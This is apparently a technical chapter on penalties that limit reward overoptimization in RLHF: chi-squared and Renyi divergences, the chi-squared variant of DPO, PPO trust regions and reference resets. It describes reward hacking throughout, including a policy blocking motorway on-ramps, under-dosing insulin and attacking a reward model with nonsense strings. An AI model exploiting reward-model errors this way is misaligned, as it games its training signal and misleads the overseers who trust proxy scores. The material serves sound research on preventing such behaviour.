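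## Chi-squared and other penalties on the density ratio

KL divergence can miss a serious reward-model error because it counts only the logarithm of the density ratio. A penalty on the ratio itself reacts far more strongly when a policy starts producing text that the reference almost never writes. The usual choice is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-1\right)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-1$$

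The chi-squared divergence is zero when the policy and the reference are identical. If the policy keeps only a fraction f of the reference's output, the divergence is 1/f − 1, which is 1 for a half and 9 for a tenth.

### Why chi-squared limits the growth of error

Let w be a response's density ratio and e the reward model's error on it, meaning proxy reward minus true reward. Write ē for the average error on the reference's responses. When the policy moves from the reference to π, the average error changes by

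$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big]$$

Subtracting ē from e makes no difference, because w − 1 averages zero under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is √χ², and that of e − ē is σ, the standard deviation of the error. The average error therefore changes by at most σ√χ².

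*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves the bound in this form. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) had proved a version for language models that is looser and doesn't shrink to zero when the policy stays at the reference. Neither version counts reward-model error that is the same on every response, which is harmless because it doesn't change which responses the policy is trained to favor.

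For the overrated response whose probability training raises from one in a million to 1%, χ² is about 100 and σ is 0.1, so the upper bound on the increase in average error is 1, which equals the actual increase. The bound is exact whenever the policy raises responses in proportion to how much the reward model overrates them, so no smaller bound can be guaranteed if only σ is known about the error. A KL bound needs an assumption about the tails of the error. If the errors were normally distributed with the same σ, the KL divergence of 0.08 nats would limit the increase to 0.04.

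Papers define the divergence in two ways. Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front, so they would report 50 for this example. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) omits the half, as does the formula above. A coefficient copied from one convention to the other is wrong by a factor of two.

### Pessimism from chi-squared, positive probabilities from KL

Huang and colleagues propose a mixed penalty of (β/2)χ² + β KL. At its optimum, a response's density ratio z satisfies

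$$z+\log z = \frac{r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta}$$

where c(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add to one. Under KL alone, the left side is just log z. If rewards range from 0 to R, KL lets the ratio rise as high as about e^{R/β}, whereas the mixed penalty holds it near 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, those limits are 485 million and 21.

The earlier example shows how this affects a policy. D is the usual answer, E is a sound alternative, and F is an odd answer that is overrated. Suppose F has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a true reward of −5, while both rewards are 1.0 for D and 0.9 for E.

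| Penalty | β | D | E | F | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| KL | 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 96.7% | −4.80 |
| KL | 0.192 | 58.8% | 23.2% | 17.9% | −0.10 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 71.0% | 28.1% | 0.9% | 0.92 |

At the same β, the mixed penalty is stronger than the KL penalty. To make the comparison fair, the third row uses a KL penalty strong enough to give the same odds between D and E as the mixed penalty. F still makes up 18% of the output under this KL penalty, compared with less than 1% under the mixed penalty.

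Chi-squared alone would limit F, but it can reduce the probability of a good response to exactly zero. With F's proxy reward back at 0.9 and β at 0.05, a pure penalty of (β/2)χ² drops E completely, although E is only 0.1 worse than D. KL alone keeps E at 8%, and the mixed penalty keeps it at 18%. KL prevents this because the slope of z log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, so raising a response's probability slightly above zero always improves the objective.

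The chi-squared term supplies the pessimism by heavily penalizing reliance on responses that the reference rarely produces, and the KL term keeps probabilities above zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee against overoptimization for any KL weight γβ with 0 < γ ≤ 1, so a developer can make the KL term much smaller without weakening the guarantee.

The amount of variety does depend on γ. The lowest density ratio that the optimum allows is roughly e^{−R/(γβ)}. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 2 × 10^{−9} for γ = 1 and 10^{−87} for γ = 0.1. A response can therefore have nonzero probability and still be too unlikely for anyone to see.

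### Chi-squared preference optimization

To train with this penalty, Huang and colleagues changed one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, solves the optimum for the reward, which gives r = β(z + log z) plus a constant, and puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[\phi(z)-\phi(z')]}}, \qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

Ordinary DPO has φ(z) = log z. The substitution works only if the optimum equation holds for every response. The equation fails for responses with zero probability, so χPO needs the KL term. With a separate reward model, a pure chi-squared penalty is enough for the guarantee.

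The proof is easiest to follow for that simpler case. Let s be the trained policy's √χ² and s* that of any comparison policy. Both policies' rewards are measured relative to the reference, and σ is the spread of the reward model's error. The trained policy maximizes proxy reward minus (β/2)χ², so it does at least as well on that objective as the comparison policy. Each policy's proxy reward is off by at most σ times its own distance. Together these facts limit how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short:

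$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \sigma s^* + \tfrac{\beta}{2}s^{*2} + \Big(\sigma s - \tfrac{\beta}{2}s^2\Big)$$

The bracket is at most σ²/(2β), however far the trained policy moves, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the error. Choosing β = σ/s* makes the limit on the total shortfall 2σs*. If σ is 0.1 and the comparison policy keeps the best tenth of the reference's output, s* is 3 and the shortfall is at most 0.6. With a KL penalty the bracket would have no such limit, because s can be large while the KL divergence is tiny.

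The result depends on how well the reference data cover the comparison policy, not every policy that training might reach. It holds for all comparison policies at once if β is tuned for the purpose, but the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The full theorem for χPO also contains a factor of e^{2R}, which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so nobody could use the theorem to certify an actual model.

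It also assumes that the rewards implied by the policy's density ratios stay within a fixed range. This matters because χPO's loss alone, like DPO's, doesn't stop the policy from favouring a response that nobody has judged. Suppose a policy raises the probability of such a response from one in a million to nearly one. With β = 0.05, the implied reward under DPO is 0.7, which looks ordinary. Under χPO it is 50,000, so a limit on rewards rules the policy out. Neural networks don't automatically keep implied rewards within this limit.

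An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference in data requirements. A prompt has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a decent one, worth 0.5, half the time, and gives two rare ones with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1, while the other rare response and the fourth response are worth 0. The data often contain neither rare response, so the reward model may swap their values. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL optimum gives the worthless rare response 96% of the probability, compared with 0.5% under the mixed penalty.

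On this prompt a KL penalty with β = 0.15 does nearly as well. But Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a penalty that strong sacrifices too much reward. When both prompts must share one β, the KL policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. At those rates, a developer with 1,000 comparisons who wants to halve the shortfall needs a million with KL and 4,000 with χPO. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, does not improve DPO's rate.

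The χPO experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with three random seeds. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
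| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The methods were indistinguishable at DPO's standard setting (first row). χPO did much better when β was too small or training went on too long. Some of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference at equal β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive than DPO to a badly chosen β, which is useful to a developer who can't measure true reward. It provides little evidence that a well-tuned χPO model beats a well-tuned DPO model.

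### Both ends of the penalty

Chi-squared and KL are both f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio z over the reference's responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse the whole family in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. When f keeps every probability above zero, the optimum satisfies βf′(z) = r − c, so the slope f′ determines how the ratio responds to reward.

| Penalty | Slope f′(z) | As z falls to 0 | As z grows | Sensitivity to reward error |
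|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log z + 1 | Falls without limit | Grows like log z | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 2(z − 1) | Stops at −2 | Grows like z | 1/(2z) |
| KL plus chi-squared | log z + 2z − 1 | Falls without limit | Grows like z | 1/(1 + 2z) |
| Forward KL | −1/z | Falls without limit | Never exceeds 0 | z |
| Jensen–Shannon | log[2z/(1 + z)] | Falls without limit | Never exceeds 0.69 | 1 + z |

The slope of f near zero determines whether the policy can abandon a response, and the slope at high ratios determines how far an overrated response can rise. Developers use the KL penalty to control both, but a single f can control one much more tightly than the other. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon strongly penalize abandoning existing responses but do little to restrain new ones, so they suit an exact checker better than a learned reward model.

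The last column gives each penalty's sensitivity, which is the relative change in a response's probability divided by the small change in r/β that causes it, ignoring renormalization. At a density ratio of 10, the same reward error changes the probability 1/21 as much under KL plus chi-squared as under KL, and 10 times as much under forward KL as under KL. Wu and colleagues' bounds on learning from newly collected comparisons include the largest value of this sensitivity as a constant. This maximum is below 1 for KL plus chi-squared, exactly 1 for KL and at least 1 for forward KL.

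The experiments are small simulations with 10 possible responses and a linear reward. Policies trained with the mixture came closer to their optimum than those trained with KL. But the theory measures each policy against the best one under its own penalty, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a higher true reward.

The optimum equation also shows that, under all these penalties, the density ratio depends on a response only through its proxy score. If an excellent rare answer and a nonsensical one both score 2.0, each f-divergence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The choice of f affects how sharply the policy favours high scores, but it adds no information about which high scores are correct.

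### Rényi divergences and very heavy tails

The Rényi divergence of order α raises the density ratio to a power before averaging:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

(This α is an order and has nothing to do with the entropy coefficient.) As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Zhang and colleagues show that under a fixed Rényi limit, the best policy normally multiplies each reference probability by a power of the reward above a threshold t:

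$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\max(0,\;r(x,y)-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The multiplier grows in proportion to r − t at order 2 and to the square root of r − t at order 3, whereas KL's multiplier grows exponentially. At orders 2 and 3, responses below the threshold get zero probability, so a developer who wants to keep them needs to add another term.

Penalties on high density ratios prevent much of the exploitation of heavy-tailed reward errors that a KL penalty allows. In the earlier example with a power-law tail of 1/t³, a policy gained 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats by making 1% of its output responses that scored above 1,000. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is about 100,000, and raising the threshold increases it further.

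The chi-squared penalty fails if σ is infinite, because the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is then useless. For example, if the tail falls only like 1/t^{1.5}, the penalty for gaining 10 points is about 100/√t, which approaches zero as t grows. A penalty of order α works for power-law tails that fall faster than 1/t^{α/(α−1)}, so order 4 handles this case and any other exponent above 1.33.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for lighter tails, including some that are still too heavy for KL, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence caps the increase in proxy reward. The cap doesn't ensure that the true reward improves.

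Their result came from artificially heavy-tailed rewards and might not carry over to errors that a policy finds for itself. In a second experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The training code passed the response's token IDs directly to the reward model without the prompt, so nonsense strings could score very highly. As a check, a different reward model scored the decoded text. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept climbing while the check score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, the check score rose and then levelled off.

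All these runs used β = 1. A Rényi divergence never gets smaller as its order increases, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties, and KL might have done better with a larger β. The results support penalizing high ratios when a few extreme scores dominate training, but they don't show whether the benefit came from the penalty's shape or its strength.

### A guarantee from correlation

The bounds so far assume that we know the spread of the reward model's error. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that a reasonable proxy have a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which serves as the reference. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

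One of their environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

To get their guarantee, express both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The proxy minus ρ times the true reward then has a variance of 1 − ρ². Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to this difference and rearranging gives

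$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and both rewards are jointly normal. A policy that keeps the half of the base policy's behaviour with the highest proxy scores gains 0.80 standard deviations of proxy reward. Its chi-squared divergence is 1, so the penalty term is 0.6 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. The actual gain is 0.64. Keeping only the top tenth raises the actual gain to 1.40. But the penalty term rises to 1.8, which exceeds the proxy gain of 1.75, so the theorem no longer guarantees any true gain.

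The theorem suggests penalizing √χ² with a coefficient equal to √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs less regularization. Finding ρ requires some measurements of the true reward, but only on the base policy's behaviour, where they are easiest to get.

### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

The divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it gets into and actions it takes there. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions, given the situation. In single-turn RLHF the two comparisons are equivalent, because the policy doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

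A penalty on actions can miss small changes that accumulate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions generally can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, for almost any choice of divergence.

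Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the training code estimates the density ratio with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds for each penalty at its best coefficient (higher is better). The RLHF column uses a larger reward model's score in place of the true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
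|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

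For RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, half the standard deviation across KL's seeds, and both beat training without a penalty by more than 7 points. When the penalty applied only to actions, replacing KL with chi-squared made little difference in any of the five environments, and KL was slightly ahead in three. Applying the penalty to states and actions together improved results in all four environments where this differs from penalizing actions alone, and chi-squared then beat KL in each.

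Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients. Every method's results in the table are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best coefficient required the true reward.

The results are only a weak reason for developers of single-turn chatbots to abandon the KL penalty. They matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where each action affects what the agent sees next. For these agents, the discriminator is another learned component that can be wrong on unfamiliar behaviour.

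### Setting the strength from measured error

Robot planners provide a cleaner test of the chi-squared bound because they optimize a learned reward without training a policy. Bakshi and Bose studied a planner that samples 256 action sequences around the plan of a policy cloned from data. It scores each sequence with a reward model trained on comparisons, then executes the first action of the sequences' weighted average. The 256 samples serve as the reference. Exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty, and weights proportional to the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold correspond to a chi-squared penalty.

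They prove that reweighting cannot guarantee any gain if the error's spread σ over the proposals is at least as large as the spread of the scores. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gain in score is at most the scores' spread times √χ², and the worst-case error is σ√χ², so the error can cancel the whole gain. When σ is smaller, chi-squared weights give the best guaranteed result at the temperature λ where λ√χ² = σ, so the measured error determines the strength of the penalty.

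Picking the highest-scoring proposal does badly by this standard. With N proposals, √χ² is √(N − 1), which is about 16 for N = 256, while the best of 256 normally distributed scores is only about 3 standard deviations above average. Drawing more proposals makes the guarantee worse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against judging best-of-n by squared error, because multiplying every score by ten increases the error without changing which response wins. It proposes using win rate instead and proves that best-of-n with a different regularizer, E_M, doesn't deteriorate as n grows.

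Bakshi and Bose compared the planners on simulated robots. "Hard" search in the table uses a fixed low temperature, and the calibrated rule estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
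| Hard search, exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated chi-squared rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Switching from exponential to chi-squared weights at the same temperature helped on one task, hurt on another and made almost no difference on the rest. When both kinds of weights moved the same distance from the proposals, they produced similar true returns. Bakshi and Bose conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly because they stay closer to the proposals.

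Calibration made the larger difference. Ordinary tests of the reward model would not have provided the information needed. The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels picked the better of two held-out clips 88% of the time, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return over the planner's proposals.

These results come from small networks and simulated robots, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. But the lesson about where to measure error should transfer, because the same inequality applies to both.

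### Costs of penalizing the ratio

The density ratio of a long text is a product with one factor per token, which makes it very unstable. Suppose a policy changes each token's distribution independently, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token. KL divergence adds across tokens, giving about 2.5 nats over 500 tokens and 5 over 1,000. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies instead, giving about 145 over 500 tokens and 21,000 over 1,000. A chi-squared penalty coefficient that suits short answers can therefore be far too strong for long ones.

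Sampling makes this worse. A batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the one-in-a-million response that the policy now writes 1% of the time, and the estimated divergence is then near zero instead of 100. When the response does appear, its penalty at β = 0.05 is about 500, compared with 0.46 under KL, so it dominates the update. Huang and colleagues limit the difference in implied reward between the two responses in a pair. This keeps a single pair from dominating the update, but pairs beyond the limit no longer contribute to the policy's training.

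A worst-case bound leads to excess caution. For example, a user might want answers in a format that the reference produces once in a thousand attempts and that is worth a full point of reward. With β = 0.05, the format rises to nearly 100% of the output under KL but only about 2% under the mixed penalty. A developer who knew that the format deserved the reward could fix this with a much smaller β. The calibrated planner was similarly cautious. On the drawer and plate-slide tasks it avoided disaster but never matched the cloned policy, and on a window-opening task where harder search would have helped, it gave up some of the gain.

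None of these penalties helps if the data are consistently wrong. The bound multiplies the reward model's error on the reference's responses, and a developer usually estimates that error by comparing the model's scores with additional labels. If the labelers share a mistake, such as trusting confident answers too much, the reward model learns it and the comparison doesn't reveal it.

Bakshi and Bose saw this with the human drawer labels. When the same person labeled the scorer's training data and ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When a second person ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

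## Trust regions and moving reference models

The KL and chi-squared penalties described so far measure how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the latest batch of responses. This limit is called a trust region. It is easy to confuse with the penalties because both can use a KL divergence, but the trust region moves with the policy during training.

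### One PPO update, step by step

PPO samples a batch of responses and then makes several passes over it, adjusting the policy each time. After the first adjustment, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the batch becomes a less accurate guide the further the policy moves. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced clipping to keep this movement small. Let π_old be the policy that wrote the batch, u a token's current probability divided by its probability under π_old, and A the token's advantage. Each token contributes

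$$\min\big(u\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common value of ε is 0.2.

Suppose π_old gave a token a probability of 30%. The table shows what happens at different points in the update, for advantages of 2 and −2.

| Advantage | Current probability | u | uA | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
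|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Pushes it up |
| 2 | 39% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 27% | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | Pushes it down |
| −2 | 21% | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 39% | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Pushes it down |

Once a good token's probability passes 36%, raising it further doesn't improve the clipped objective. The probability can still go past this boundary, because all tokens share the same network weights and updates for other tokens can change it. In the last row, such updates have raised the probability of a token that should become rarer, and taking the minimum lets the update correct this. When the passes are finished, the current policy becomes π_old and every ratio returns to 1, so a good token that reached 36% can now rise to 43% before clipping removes the incentive again.

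Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies, with a penalty strength that varies from sample to sample. The strength is zero inside the clipping boundary and jumps at the boundary. For example, if the KL divergence is estimated by averaging u − 1 − log u over the old policy's samples, a coefficient of uA/(u − 1) cancels the reward's gradient beyond the boundary. For the good token at 39%, that coefficient is 8.7.

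Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. The simulator supplied the reward, so the failures came from the updates themselves and not from exploiting a reward model.

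### How small steps add up

The theory behind trust regions guarantees improvement only in the reward that training uses. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for language models:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

J is the average reward, L is the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples, ξ is the largest possible size of the reward, and T is the maximum number of tokens. D is the largest total variation distance at any token, meaning the amount of probability that moves from some next tokens to others. With T = 1,000, rewards between −1 and 1, and D = 0.001, the subtracted term is about 2, so the guarantee is weak for long responses. More importantly, J is the average proxy reward in RLHF, so a perfect trust region would ensure that the reward model's score rises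 at every update, even after the true reward has started to fall.

The example with the usual answer D, the sound alternative E and the odd, overrated answer F shows how this happens. Their proxy rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 2.0, and F's true reward is −5. Suppose each update finds the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, measured from the previous policy instead of a fixed reference.

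| Updates | D | E | F | KL from previous policy | KL from starting policy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 62.3% | 37.5% | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 60.6% | 24.4% | 15.0% | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 31.7% | 10.5% | 57.9% | 0.13 | 3.34 | −2.48 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.02 | 6.54 | −4.80 |

No update moves the policy more than 0.13 nats, but after ten updates almost every response is F. Each update multiplies a response's probability by e^r before renormalizing, so k updates multiply it by e^{kr}. This gives the same policy as a single optimization against the original reference with β = 1/k. A trust region of constant size is therefore like a reference penalty that weakens as training continues. It controls how quickly the policy leaves the reward model's training data, but not how far it goes. That makes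 it useful for a developer who plans to stop early or to retrain the reward model during training.

### Why might PPO's own limit overoptimize less?

Gao and colleagues observed something that doesn't fit this account neatly. PPO's built-in limit on policy updates also slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. They wrote that they did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

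Their runs with a KL penalty also had PPO's limit, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an explicit penalty rather than the difference between the two limits. The observation comes from the same experiment as their early-stopping result.

Penalized runs gained extra proxy reward at a given distance from the reference, but that extra reward turned out to be error, which may explain part of the difference. PPO's limit doesn't depend on where the policy started, so it doesn't select for reward close to the starting point. This explanation fits the results, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

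### Letting the reference follow the policy

Some methods keep the penalty but move the reference during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) did this with DPO and called the result trust region DPO (TR-DPO). One version blends the policy's weights into the reference after every step, and the other replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals.

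DPO's loss on a pair of responses depends on a margin m, which is β times the amount by which the policy's log-odds for the preferred response exceed the reference's. The gradient from each pair is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to responses outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that by then the gradient is too small to reverse this. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the margin to zero and the factor to 0.5.

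In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO raised the probability of responses outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO lowered it. The Pythia experiments used β = 0.05. In the table, "blend" moves the reference 60% of the way to the policy after every step, and "replace" copies the policy every 512 steps. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO's responses with DPO's on 500 prompts per task. The figures are percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

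| Model | Reference update | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Blend | 42.4 / 32.4 | 46.4 / 41.8 |
| 2.8B | Replace | 39.8 / 36.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Blend | 35.0 / 40.6 | 40.0 / 47.8 |
| 6.9B | Replace | 39.6 / 37.4 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | Blend | 40.0 / 36.0 | 43.8 / 45.0 |
| 12B | Replace | 39.4 / 34.2 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each gap is about four points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with blending and 27.7% with replacement. Those runs used different settings, blending 80% per step or replacing the reference every 32 steps. The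 DPO figure came from another paper that used the same setup.

The comparison at equal KL is a better test of whether distance from the original model causes harm. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with several values of β and measured each one's divergence from the supervised model. GPT-4 rated their answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same at small divergences. At large ones, DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO's stayed higher and reached a better peak. TR-DPO also had better ratings at equal diversity, measured by how much the responses overlapped in wording. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not produce the same benefit. Two policies equally far from the supervised model can therefore differ a good deal in quality.

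The blended reference does little to keep the policy near the original model. If the policy moves steadily and the reference closes 60% of the gap after each step, the reference is never more than about two steps behind. Drift from the original model then depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training. Because DPO trains on fixed comparisons, we can also infer little from this evidence about training with a separate reward model.

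### Reference resets and flat regions

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested moving references with a reward model. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, and periodically reset the reference to the current policy. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results.

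Resets raised the win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 69% to 76% for a 2.8-billion one, and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion Qwen model. A 1.5-billion Qwen model stayed at about 82%. TR-DPO differed from DPO by less than two points in every case. Ackermann and colleagues suggest the difference is small because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a reset could help it avoid.

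Resets help more than they should in theory. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimal policy after i rounds with resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i, as in the ten updates that led to F. But when they tried weaker penalties with a fixed reference, none matched the resets. Since the optimum is the same, the benefit must come from the path training takes. This makes the observation about PPO's implicit limit less surprising, since how a policy moves can evidently affect how much reward error it picks up.

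Their explanation is that resets lead the policy to flat regions of the reward landscape, where small changes to the network's weights hardly change the average reward. The argument has three steps:

1. Training that keeps the gradient small tends to end in flat regions.
2. In a flat region, the policy's responses are unlikely to include pairs that are nearly identical but have very different proxy rewards.
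3. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, any such pair is evidence of a reward-model error, so having fewer of them means more accurate scores.

To quantify the third step, suppose the true rewards of two similar summaries differ by at most 0.1, but the proxy rewards differ by more than 2 in a share P of the policy's pairs. The reward model's average loss on the policy's responses must then exceed the best possible loss by at least 0.25P nats.

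Measurements during training agree with this account. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply while the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. Resetting as soon as the reward stops rising would skip this later phase, so Ackermann and colleagues trained longer between resets.

They then dropped the reference altogether and penalized the size of the gradient:

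$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here φ stands for the network's weights and γ sets the penalty's strength. The training code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

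The table shows win rates for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method for each model size and stopped runs early.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
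| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets no longer had a large advantage here and did slightly worse than a fixed reference at two of the three model sizes. The gradient penalty did best at every size, but it beat the KL penalty by much only on the 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates can't be used to detect errors in its judgments.

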